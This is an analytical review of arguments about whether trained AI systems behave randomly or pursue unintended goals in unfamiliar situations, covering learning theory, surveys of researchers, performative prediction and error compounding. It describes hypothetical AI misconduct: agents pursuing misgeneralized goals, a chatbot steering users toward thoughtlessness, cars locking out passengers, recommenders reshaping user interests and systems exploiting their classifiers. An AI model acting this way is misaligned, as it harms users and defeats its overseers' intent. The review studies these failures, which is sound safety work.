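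In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offered another defense of counting, arguing that the essay counts the wrong things and that a sensible count already favors simplicity. Suppose n bits specify a model, and a behavior requires particular values for only k of them. The other n − k bits can take any value, so 2^(n−k) of the 2^n possible models show this behavior, a share of 2^(−k). Many more models therefore show simple behaviors than complicated ones, and this count predicts that networks generalize. Byrnes thought that it still predicts arbitrary goals, because "pick a goal at random and keep it" is a short specification. Another commenter asked what the counting still adds once simplicity determines the weights.

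The forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) traces such disputes to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks two random endpoints on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the process that generates the chord. The post argues that the same holds for the goals of future AI systems.

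Whether to expect noise outside the training distribution depends on what we assume is equally likely. If every function that fits the training data is equally likely, behavior in new situations will almost certainly be patternless. If every goal that fits the data is equally likely, behavior will be consistent and probably unintended. If every setting of the weights is equally likely, the answer depends on how many settings produce each kind of behavior. None of these assumptions describes how developers train networks.

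One commenter replied that almost any reasonable way of dividing up the possibilities leaves friendly goals with a tiny share. The post's author answered that only a tiny share of the possible DNA sequences for animals at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce an animal with legs, but natural selection makes legs common. The author accepts that such counts are some evidence, but gives them less weight the further they are from how developers train a system.

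### Published arguments from learning theory

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give the clearest recent argument from i.i.d. theory to a skeptical conclusion. They start with empirical risk minimization and point out that a trained model's ability to generalize depends on the assumption that training, test and deployment data come from one fixed distribution. They then argue that this assumption fails wherever human intelligence operates, because people and their environments are *non-ergodic*.

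In an ergodic process, the average over time along a single history equals the average across all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith take a counterexample from Ole Peters's work on ergodicity in economics. Suppose that in each round a gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5 percent per round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But over many rounds, a typical gambler loses about 5 percent per round (√(1.5 · 0.6) ≈ 0.95), so the average across gamblers does not predict what happens to any one of them.

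They argue that if the data come from such a process, deployment data will differ from training data, and a low empirical risk provides no guarantee of future performance. They hold that this is always true of data generated by human intelligence, that nobody can build adequate models of such systems, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is therefore impossible.

The statement about guarantees is correct if the distributions differ, but non-ergodicity alone does not make them differ. Suppose someone picks one of two coins with different biases at random and tosses it forever. The long-run share of heads depends on which coin was picked, so the process is non-ergodic, but before one knows which coin it is, the probability of heads is the same for every toss. A shift requires something more, such as a model learning from one coin and then having to predict the other.

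The step from "no guarantee" to "impossible" is larger. The theorems apply to any learner, including a person who learns from examples, so they give people no guarantee about new situations either. Yet Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to such situations without preparation. They think machines differ because computers can only run mathematical models, and mathematics cannot capture complex systems like the brain. Their argument depends on this claim, which does not come from learning theory.

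Landgrebe and Smith also expect machines to fail on token sequences that are absent from their training material. But long prompts are usually new as whole sequences, and language models often handle them well. György and colleagues trained a network on logic puzzles from one generator, and it solved 99.9 percent of the puzzles from another. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that models achieve measurable, though more modest, results on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data. They also say that flaws in popular benchmarks do not prove their thesis.

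Their claim is about capability. If true, it would defeat the argument for AI risk, because a system that cannot cope with new situations cannot competently pursue a bad outcome in them. But it gives no reason to think that a system that does cope would lack a goal, so it differs from the claim that off-distribution behavior is noise.

Other published doubts do not rely on an inference from missing guarantees to patternless behavior. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2020) present a theorem that learning from i.i.d. data is "non-strategic", and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that errors accumulate as a language model produces a sequence.

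Belrose and Pope come closer to the doubt about goals when they imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system searched through vastly more plans, they expect it would exploit the classifier's quirks, for instance by telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than scheme against lawsuits in creative ways. They base this on how trained classifiers behave at extremes. The system might still be quite consistent, because if it always kept the staff cleaning, it would reliably bring about one outcome, though not the one its classifier was meant to measure.

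The lack of a published version of this argument does not show that few researchers believe it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that hardly any scholarly work systematically develops the case against existential risk from AI, although critics often appear in the media. Many researchers may never have written down why they are not worried.

### The reasons researchers give

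In 2020, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked why practitioners ignored the alignment problem, the possibility that an AI system maximizes the reward its designers specified in a way they did not want. One reason they gave was that the problem presupposes an advanced form of AI, and nobody can predict when or whether it will exist. They also argued that the literature does not distinguish a system that changes the world as part of optimizing its reward from one whose use has unforeseen side effects. Without this distinction, they argued, every technology counts as unsafe. Cars, for example, would count as unsafe because they contribute to climate change.

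They shared the doubts about advanced AI to some extent. They thought that learning from data faced limits on computation and on the number of examples, and that learning from experience depended on simulators that nobody could build for most real environments. These doubts concern what AI will be able to do. This account is also three researchers' view of their colleagues, not a survey result.

Grace (2017) reports on a survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers what misunderstandings of AI research lay behind people's concerns about future risks. 74 respondents answered in their own words. Grace thought the first three categories of answers in her summary expressed basically the same view: current AI does a few things well, needs very well-specified problems and often fails on slight variations of what it can do, so human-level AI is extremely far away.

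The remark about slight variations could come from experience with distribution shift. But respondents used it to argue that AI is weak, not that a more capable system would have no goals. The question also asked them to explain why other people worry, not their own lack of worry. Grace suspected that some had misunderstood the disagreement. Many researchers assume that nobody should worry about dangers decades away, so they think people who worry about AI expect it to be dangerous soon.

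For the collection *Interviews*, Vael Gates spoke with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, 92 of them chosen at random from those who had submitted papers to two major machine learning conferences. Gates presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation.

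Those who disagreed commonly said that normal AI development would solve such problems, that humans have alignment problems too, that developers would test systems before using them, that nobody would design the objective so badly, or that alignment need not be perfect. Random behavior in new situations was not among the common reasons. The answer about testing is connected to the i.i.d. assumption, because tests are informative about a system's later behavior only to the extent that they resemble its use. If the i.i.d. framework influences researchers' views, it may do so by making them trust tests rather than expect random behavior.

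Gates also compared fields and found that more than half of the researchers whose websites or Google Scholar profiles listed mathematics or theory never called the argument valid. The same was true of researchers in computing, computer vision and natural language processing, so training in theory is at best one explanation among several for this skepticism. The interviews are also limited because Gates did not ask everyone every question, and one person assigned most of the labels used to sort the answers, without a systematic second check.

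*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) also draws on the interviews. Field used a language model to extract objections from 42 of the transcripts, turned the nine main ones into statements, and asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed. None of the statements is about unfamiliar situations. The closest is that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", which 37 percent agreed with. 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27 percent thought that existing machine learning paradigms could produce it. One respondent wrote in a free-text answer that language models have no intrinsic motivations, but did not appeal to learning theory.

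Field also found that 43 percent of all respondents, and 26 percent of the academics, said they had never heard of empirical risk minimization or knew only the name. For these people, the formal theory is unlikely to be a conscious reason for doubt. They could still have absorbed the assumption in practice, since anyone who randomly splits a dataset into training and test examples relies on something like it.

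Field observed that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts, which fits the idea that knowing machine learning makes people more skeptical. But Field attributes this to those participants' focus on future systems, and the sample included AI safety researchers, who worried more than the others and knew those concepts less well.

Field attributes much of the skepticism to unfamiliarity with the arguments. 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to say that future AIs will be tools without goals (29 versus 41 percent) or that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation between familiarity and the second view was −0.23, which corresponds to only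 about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. Field had participants read short texts, some of which argued that AI is dangerous, and found no significant change in their opinions. In Gates's interviews, people who had heard of AI alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the skepticism, but there is more direct evidence that doubts about how soon or whether advanced AI will arrive contribute to it, because researchers keep giving those doubts as reasons.

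These answers may not describe current opinion. Grace published the oldest in 2017, and the newest date from early 2025 at the latest. Field warns that even results a few years old may no longer hold, because views change quickly as AI progresses. About 10 percent of the people Field contacted responded, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so.

No study seems to have tested whether the i.i.d. framework causes researchers' doubts about goal pursuit. Such a study could describe the CoinRun agent and the moved coin to researchers, ask them what the agent will do and why, and compare the answers of those who know learning theory with the answers of those who don't. It could also remind a random half of them of the PAC theorem before asking. Existing surveys covered timelines, catastrophe and control in general, so a researcher who believes that off-distribution behavior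 is noise had little chance to say so.

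## The theorem that learning from data is "non-strategic"

Landgrebe and Smith took the i.i.d. assumption as a reason to think that machines will fail, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took it as a reason to think that most machine learning is safe. Their 2020 theorem concerns learners that receive a fixed supply of independent examples, which include many systems that recognize images or predict text. Such a learner cannot change the world in its favor while it learns, so they conclude that it does not have the alignment problem as they redefine it. The proof is short and valid, so how reassuring it is depends on the definitions.

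### The definitions

Misalignment is *strategic* if a learner changes the world as part of optimizing its reward, and *agnostic* if the finished system causes harm only later, as a side effect. One of their examples of an agnostic learner is Netflix's recommendation system, which learned from data about viewers and their preferences. Binge viewing emerged only after the system launched. They see this as no different from cattle farming adding methane to the atmosphere.

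The formal version uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. An *alignment verifier* is a function R_a that takes a sequence of states of the environment and returns 1 if the sequence is in line with human interests and 0 if it is not. A distribution P over sequences s is *δ-aligned* if

P[R_a(s) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ.

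With δ = 0.001, for instance, at most one sequence in 1,000 goes against human interests.

A *buffered environment* is a stand-in for the real world, such as a simulator. It has the same observations and actions as the real environment but its own set of states, which may leave a lot out. For example, a driving simulator might track cars and pedestrians but not whether professional drivers lose their jobs.

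A learner is *non-strategic* if it learns in a buffered environment and the policy it learns yields a δ-aligned distribution there. The label doesn't depend on what the policy does in the real world.

### The proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first describe learning from data as a special case of reinforcement learning. Each state is an example x with its correct label y. The agent observes x, its action is the answer h(x), and its reward is the negative of the average loss. The buffered environment is the training set, and each new state is a training example picked uniformly at random.

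In this environment, the choice of hypothesis does not affect which example comes next. The verifier receives the states (x, y) but not the answers h(x). The distribution of sequences it receives is therefore the same for every hypothesis, so if it is δ-aligned for one, it is δ-aligned for all. If the data pass verification, then, the learner is non-strategic.

If the verifier for the program that reads handwritten digits accepts every sequence of envelopes with correct labels, a hypothesis that reads every digit correctly passes with probability 1. So does a hypothesis that answers "seven" to everything, because the verifier checks only the envelopes and the correct labels. The proof doesn't depend on the loss function either. If developers reversed the sign of the loss and trained a medical classifier to get as many diagnoses wrong as possible, the learner would still be non-strategic.

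The paper defines the verifier on states alone and describes this as no loss of generality. That is reasonable in most environments, because an action that matters affects a later state. If a car is steered into a wall, for example, the next state contains a wrecked car. But in the proof's environment, answers have no effect on later states, because the next state is another random example. If the states included a record of the answers, the verifier could distinguish good hypotheses from bad ones, and the proof would fail.

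### What the theorem leaves out

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a non-strategic learner can produce a harmful policy. For example, a self-driving car built entirely from data could put drivers out of work and lead to social unrest. They class all such harm as either a "butterfly effect" or malicious use, and regard neither as specific to AI.

This seems fair for unemployment, since other technologies also put people out of work, but it is less convincing for harm that a system does through its own outputs. If the medical classifier labels patients with tumors as healthy, it does harm without anyone misusing it, and the harm isn't a remote consequence of complicated social dynamics. The paper's definitions still put this harm in one of those two categories, because the learner's objective concerned only the buffered environment.

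The definitions also classify learners by how they learn, so a learner's class is little evidence of whether the trained system pursues a goal. Suppose developers record skilled people playing CoinRun, with the coin always at the right end, and train a network on randomly chosen pairs of a screen and the player's next move. This is learning from data, so the theorem applies. Then they let the network play. Its moves now determine which screens it sees next, and if it has learned the rule "go to the right end", it will run past the coin in level after level where the coin has been moved. In that case, a non-strategic learner has produced a system that pursues an unintended goal.

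The theorem shows that training on a fixed dataset cannot reward a hypothesis for changing the dataset. This rules out one way a system could learn to manipulate the world, which is by being rewarded for manipulation during training. The theorem gives no reason to expect that the system's outputs in new situations will be noise.

### Their warnings about learning from experience

The paper is much less reassuring about reinforcement learning. If the agent trains in a simulator, people can check its policy by running a series of trials and seeing no failures, but only if they can recognize a bad outcome. The paper calls the possibility that they can't "the matrix problem", after the film, and leaves open when they can. Its example is a chatbot with the reward "make people happy". The chatbot might find that people with lower IQs tend to be happier and steer its users toward a carefree, thoughtless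 life. If the simulator does not represent IQ explicitly, a person who inspects the outcome would see only happy users.

They write that training an agent by reinforcement in the real world is "not safe categorically". They are especially worried about combining the two methods, where a company trains a decent product on data, releases it, and lets it keep learning from experience. They thought the technology of 2020 already made this possible.

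They imagine a fleet of self-driving cars that learns in this way. Its reward penalizes accidents, driving below the legal speed, and jerky motion. One day all the cars stop. The confused passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive off along the highway at exactly the legal speed, smoothly and without accidents, with no passengers to interfere. The reward covered safety, usefulness and comfort, but nobody had specified that people should be able to use the cars.

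The system in the argument by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann also learns first from data and then from rewards, although the second stage can happen before release. The theorem covers at most the first stage, so even someone who accepts all the definitions cannot use it to dismiss that argument.

### When predictions change what they predict

The proof assumes that the next example is independent of the model's answers. This is often false once people act on the model's predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions *performative* if they influence the outcome they predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as distribution shift caused by deploying a model.

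In place of a single distribution, Perdomo and colleagues use a *distribution map*, which assigns to each setting θ of the model's parameters the distribution D(θ) that results from using that model. The *performative risk* is the model's expected loss under the distribution it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where the example Z comes from D(θ).

They illustrate the consequences with a biased coin, and the same mathematics fits the bank. Let X be 1 for applicants who have missed payments before and −1 for the others. The model predicts that an applicant will default with probability 1/2 + θX. Suppose the true probability is

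1/2 + 0.2X + 0.2θX,

where the last term is the effect of the interest rate. (These default rates are unrealistically high, but they keep the arithmetic simple.)

Before the bank uses any model, θ is 0, and 70 percent of the first group default. A model trained on these data has θ = 0.2 and correctly predicts a 70 percent default rate. The bank then raises the first group's interest rates, and 74 percent of the group default. Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.24 and a prediction of 74 percent, but using this model raises the default rate to 74.8 percent. Further rounds approach θ = 0.25, where the predicted and actual default rates are both 75 percent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining on the data it generates returns the same model.

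The stable model does not have the lowest performative risk, however:

| Model | θ | Predicted default rate, first group | Actual rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.20 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| After one retraining | 0.24 | 74.0% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Stable model | 0.25 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Lowest performative risk | 0.33 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

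The last model has the smallest error even though it overstates the default rate by almost seven percentage points. Its exaggerated predictions push the first group's default rate up and the second group's down, so outcomes in both groups are closer to certain and easier to predict.

The word "strategic" is meant to distinguish having an incentive to change the world from merely changing it, and the example shows both. Each round of retraining treats the latest data as given, so it counts as learning from data and is non-strategic by the 2020 definition. Yet the successive models raise the first group's default rate from 70 to 75 percent, with no reward for doing so. A learner would prefer the last model, which raises the rate to 76.7 percent, only if it took its own influence into account. Systems can therefore change the world a good deal without any incentive to, and an incentive can make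 them change it more.

These predictions were self-fulfilling, but predictions can also be self-defeating. For example, a traffic app might publish a number θ between 0 and 1 as the chance of a jam on a certain road. If θ is at least 1/2, all drivers avoid the road and there is no jam; if θ is lower, they all take it and there is one. Retraining then makes the published number alternate between 1 and 0 forever. In this example, which Perdomo and colleagues give in abstract form, no stable model exists, and the best choice is to publish 1/2 every day, even though it is always off by 1/2.

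"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the population responds weakly enough to the deployed model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model's parameters, γ is the loss's minimum curvature, and β limits how quickly the loss's gradient changes. If the response is stronger, retraining can fail to converge.

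Recent work relaxes this condition. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers outcomes that depend partly on the model and partly on something the model cannot affect, such as the quality of a video on a platform that predicts how long people will watch. Suppose that quality alone accounts for 10 minutes of watching and that every predicted minute adds 1.5 more, because the platform shows promising videos more prominently. With plain retraining, the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of the right size on large predictions, they settle at 20 minutes, while people watch for 40. The predictions are too low, but a video with twice the quality gets twice the prediction, so the ranking reflects quality despite the strong feedback. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, also let the data shift because of changes in the outside world.

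*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the more a model changes a population, the less reliably one can learn about that population from a sample. In one example, a company tests a new route planner on users in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test users behave as predicted and everyone else does the opposite, so the planner looks better in the test than it is. The paper still derives generalization bounds, but they assume that the data respond continuously to the model, and they depend on the share of drivers who change their route because of the predictions.

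Language models can also affect their own training data, because text they write ends up on the internet and in later datasets. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that the resulting shift depends on the initial human text. Losses of quality and diversity were larger when that text had a more varied vocabulary, and smaller when it was higher in quality or more varied in meaning. Political lean could grow, shrink or reverse, depending on the lean of the human text. Hardt derives conditions under which the starting model's influence fades with repeated training on a mixture of real and generated text.

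### When training rewards the influence

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study whether learners come to exploit *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behavior. For example, a news recommender with low accuracy can get better at predicting clicks, or it can change its audience until clicks are easy to predict. Like Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, they hold that the i.i.d. assumption rules out the second option in theory, but they add that this option is often available in practice, such as when a system keeps learning from a stream of users.

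They call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not. To find out what keeps an incentive hidden, they built very simple tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. The learner can therefore reduce its later error by accepting a larger error now.

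Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the current error, almost never exploited the loophole. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often exploited the loophole. The measure of performance had not changed, but selection favored learners that had benefited from their own earlier influence.

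In a second test, an agent repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting against its own previous choice. Defecting always raised the immediate reward by half a point and lowered the next round's reward by a full point. The agent was supposed to maximize only the immediate reward, so it should have defected. With population-based training, agents often cooperated. Q-learning, a simpler method without such selection, also failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Because the agent usually repeated its last choice, it tended to cooperate in rounds where the reward was already higher from having just cooperated, and Q-learning wrongly attributed that higher reward to the current choice.

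Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increased readers' interest in the topic and affected who kept using the service. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from its own influence. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

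The experiments use toy environments designed to allow influence, but they show that a learner may ignore an incentive under one training procedure and exploit it under another, with the same loss or reward. Anyone who wants to apply the 2020 theorem to a real system therefore has to examine how the system learns, including any selection among models, and whether its outputs affect the data it will be judged on. Krueger and colleagues note that training on human ratings can raise the same problem, since one way to get better ratings is to change what people like.

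### Sampling requirements instead of examples

In October 2026, two of the theorem's three authors, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, proposed a framework called *Aligned-PAC learning*. Their paper does not cite the theorem and addresses a different question, whether a model that meets the requirements developers trained it on will also meet other requirements that express the same intention.

They write a requirement as a triple (ℓ, D, τ), for its loss function, its distribution of situations and its limit on the expected loss. For a self-driving car that learns by imitating people, one requirement might concern stop signs, because human drivers often roll through them although the law demands a full stop. The loss would be 1 if the car fails to stop and 0 if it stops, the situations would be approaches to stop signs, and the limit might be 0.01. Requirements come from a distribution T, and the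 aim is to find a model h with a low probability of violating a randomly chosen one:

P[E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ], where (ℓ, D, τ) comes from T and x from D.

Doing better than the limit on one requirement earns no credit toward another.

The loss here depends on what the model does, unlike the verifier in the 2020 proof. A car that drives through a stop sign violates a requirement, but the verifier would have received only the stop sign and the correct response. In reinforcement learning, the loss can cover everything the model does during a task, including how its early actions affect later ones. But the tasks still come from a fixed distribution, so the basic framework does not represent a model whose answers today change the tasks it will face next month.

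Their test of a finished model samples 600 requirements, with 35 examples each. These numbers come from two short calculations. Developers accept the model only if its average loss is within the limit on every sampled requirement. A model that exceeds the limit by more than γ = 0.1 on more than a fraction ε = 0.01 of all requirements should pass with probability at most δ = 0.05.

First, consider a single requirement on which the model's true loss exceeds the limit by more than 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, its average loss on k examples still falls within the limit with probability at most

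e^(−2kγ²) = e^(−0.02k).

This is below one half once k is at least ln 2/0.02, or about 34.7, so 35 examples expose such a violation at least half the time.

Second, more than 1 percent of requirements have such a violation, so each randomly chosen requirement exposes the model with probability at least 0.01 · 1/2 = 0.005. The probability that it passes n of them is at most

(1 − 0.005)^n ≤ e^(−0.005n),

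which is no more than 0.05 once n is at least ln 20/0.005, or 599.1. The full test takes 600 requirements and 21,000 examples. If requirements are expensive to write, developers can use fewer and test each more thoroughly: with 100 examples each, 347 requirements are enough.

The test protects against accepting a bad model, but it may reject a good one. With only 35 examples per requirement, chance can push a good model's average loss over the limit. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a 95 percent chance of passing all 600 requirements only if the model's true loss is at least about 0.37 below the limit on each one. More examples per requirement would shrink this margin.

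The test needs independent draws of requirements from T, independent examples for each requirement, and a model that the developers fixed in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could write the requirements. A system that works the same way each time, with fresh randomness, would fit their assumptions. One that looks for a particular model's weaknesses might find more of them, but the theory would no longer apply without changes.

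They also propose a way to meet many requirements at once. It trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to requirements that earlier models met poorly, and then picks one of the models at random for each task. If some model could meet every requirement by some margin, and each round of training gets close enough to the best result for its weights, this random mixture meets every training requirement on average over the choice of model. For 600 requirements, a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, and 95 percent confidence, the theorem shows that about 30,000 rounds are enough, with a model trained in each round.

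None of this shows that the mixture meets requirements outside the training set. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say the main open question is how many requirements a model must learn from before success on them carries over to unseen ones. For a finite set of hypotheses, the answer follows from the union bound, as it does for ordinary examples. They have no answer for large neural networks, though developers can still test a trained model on new requirements.

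They also leave open how to choose T so that it represents what people want. A thousand near-copies of one requirement, for instance, would add little. An AI generator might also share blind spots with the model it is supposed to test. For the CoinRun agent, one requirement could be to collect the coin when it is on a ledge. If one requirement in 10,000 were like this, a test with 600 requirements would include none of them about 94 percent of the time. If T never produced one, sampling more requirements would not show what the agent does when the coin is somewhere else.

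Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite research on goal misgeneralization as work that already connects alignment failures to generalization, and they do not treat behavior in new situations as noise.

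## The argument that errors accumulate over a sequence

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that mistakes must therefore pile up. One slide of *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a lecture at Harvard, contains the whole argument. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

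P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

If e is 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct about 37 percent of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004 percent. LeCun concluded that language models of this kind are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

In social media posts reproduced on the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he conceded that training can reduce e but said it cannot eliminate the problem. By the formula, halving e doubles the length at which half of all answers are correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, puts this length at about 70 tokens for an e of 1 percent and about 700 for 0.1 percent. For this length to reach 100,000 tokens, e would have to be about seven in a million.

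LeCun has since qualified the argument. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he granted that independence between errors is a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). His slides for a September 2025 seminar at New York University gave the same formula with the words "assuming independence of errors", according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

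In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun criticizes language models without using the formula for accumulating errors. He says developers can fine-tune a model for common questions, but there will always be prompts unlike those in the training set, and "then you get nonsense". This is close to the view that off-distribution behavior is noise. But he offers no measurements, and he is talking about wrong answers from language models, not about AI in general. He wants to build systems with a model of the world, which he thinks could plan their way through situations they have never faced. He also cites the no-free-lunch theorems, but only to argue that no intelligence can be completely general.

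### What the formula assumes

Miranda lists three assumptions: every token is equally likely to be wrong, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. A more general formula shows how much each of them matters. Let e_t be the probability that token t takes the answer outside the correct set, given that all earlier tokens stayed inside. Then, without any assumption about independence,

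P(correct) = (1 − e_1) · (1 − e_2) · … · (1 − e_n).

If e_t never falls below some fixed positive number, the probability of a correct answer shrinks at least exponentially, whether or not the errors are independent. The argument therefore depends on whether e_t falls as the text gets longer. If e_t were 0.01/t for token t, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct 95 percent of the time and one of 1,000 tokens 93 percent of the time. Errors could become rarer in this way if earlier text narrows down what can sensibly come next.

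Whether a model can recover depends partly on what counts as correct. If it has to copy a long number, one wrong digit spoils the result. If it has to write a working program, it can make a mistake, notice it and fix it. Miranda suggests modeling this case as a process that moves between two states, on track and off track. Suppose a model on track slips with probability 0.01 at each token, and a model off track recovers with probability 0.1. After enough tokens, the probability of being on track settles at

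0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91.

It is 91 percent after 100 tokens and still 91 percent after 1,000. Miranda proposes testing which model better fits systems that check their own steps, for instance with software that verifies proofs, but reports no results.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

Research on imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert, suggests why recovery might be hard. Suppose a network learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. If it drifts toward the edge of the road, it sees views that are rare in the recordings, because the good driver rarely went there. It may then steer worse and drift further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that the i.i.d. assumption fails here because the learner's actions influence its later inputs. They show that errors can compound and derive a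 bound that grows with the square of the task's length.

The bound follows from a short calculation. Let a task have T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let the expert's cost be 0. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits, averaged over the steps. Until its first mistake, the learner follows the expert's path, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t, its error rate on the expert's states at that step. From then on it can lose at most 1 per step, or at most T in total. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

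(ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_T) · T = εT · T = εT².

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound εT² is 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, and the error rate stayed the same, the extra cost would be εT, or 0.1. The extra cost reaches 10 only if all the mistakes fall on the first step, where a mistake has a probability of 0.1 and a cost of 100. If every step has the same error rate, the limit is 0.001 · (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5.

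These figures describe a worst case. The derivation assigns the maximum cost to every step after the first mistake because the training data give no guarantee about those steps, not because there is evidence that the learner will do badly on them. If a car gets back on the road within five steps of each mistake, its expected extra cost is about 0.001 · 100 · 5 = 0.5, and this cost grows in proportion to T.

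Behavior with a high loss can also follow a consistent pattern. A car that drives straight to the same lake after every mistake and a car that steers at random count the same in the bound, because both lose 1 per step. LeCun's formula likewise counts an answer as wrong whether it is gibberish or a well-organized argument for a false conclusion.

One remedy is to train the learner on the states that it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method for this called DAgger. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes its loop. The expert and the current learner share control, the expert labels the states they reach with the right action, and the new labels join all the earlier data. Then a new learner trains on the whole collection, and the loop begins again. Ross,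 Gordon and Bagnell found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a 3D racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

The bound changes because ε now refers to a different set of states. If the learner errs on a fraction ε of the states that it visits itself, it makes εT mistakes on average. Suppose an expert who took over right after a mistake could always limit the damage to u. Then the expected extra cost is at most

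u · ε · T.

With u = 5, this is 0.5 in the example. The bound grows linearly with T as long as u doesn't grow with T. If one mistake can send the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The method also needs an expert who can label unusual states and a learner that can do well on them.

Quadratic growth can disappear without such help. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster and colleagues, 2024) reconsiders how the length of a task affects plain imitation. A simple case shows why the dependence can be milder, using the PAC reasoning for a finite set H with whole demonstrations as the i.i.d. examples. Suppose one hypothesis in H always acts exactly as the expert does, and training picks a hypothesis that matches the expert at every step of N demonstrations. A hypothesis that departs from the expert somewhere in more than a fraction r of all tasks passes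 with probability at most e^(−rN). By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen hypothesis departs from the expert in at most a fraction

r = ln(|H|/δ) / N

of tasks. Each departure costs at most T, so the expected extra cost is at most rT. With a million hypotheses, δ = 0.05 and 17,000 demonstrations, r is about 0.001 and the extra cost in a 100-step task is at most 0.1. If tasks are ten times as long, the limit with the same number of demonstrations is 1, ten times as much instead of a hundred.

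The quadratic bound multiplies the chance of a mistake by the loss it can cause, and both grow with T. Treating each whole demonstration as a single example limits the chance of a mistake directly. This depends on H containing a perfect imitator and not having to grow with the length of the task. It also guarantees nothing about starting conditions that the demonstrations never include.

### How errors accumulate in language models

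A language model that learns to predict human text learns by imitation, and its training data seldom include text that people wrote to follow a model's mistakes. But developers also train models on the models' own outputs. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun himself describes how a model generates many answers, people rate them or a computer checks them, and training then favors the good ones. As in DAgger, the training data include situations that result from the model's own outputs, although the feedback is a rating and not the action an expert would take next.

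Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption that all tokens are equally risky. They divide an answer into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and n − k others that grammar and nearby text largely determine:

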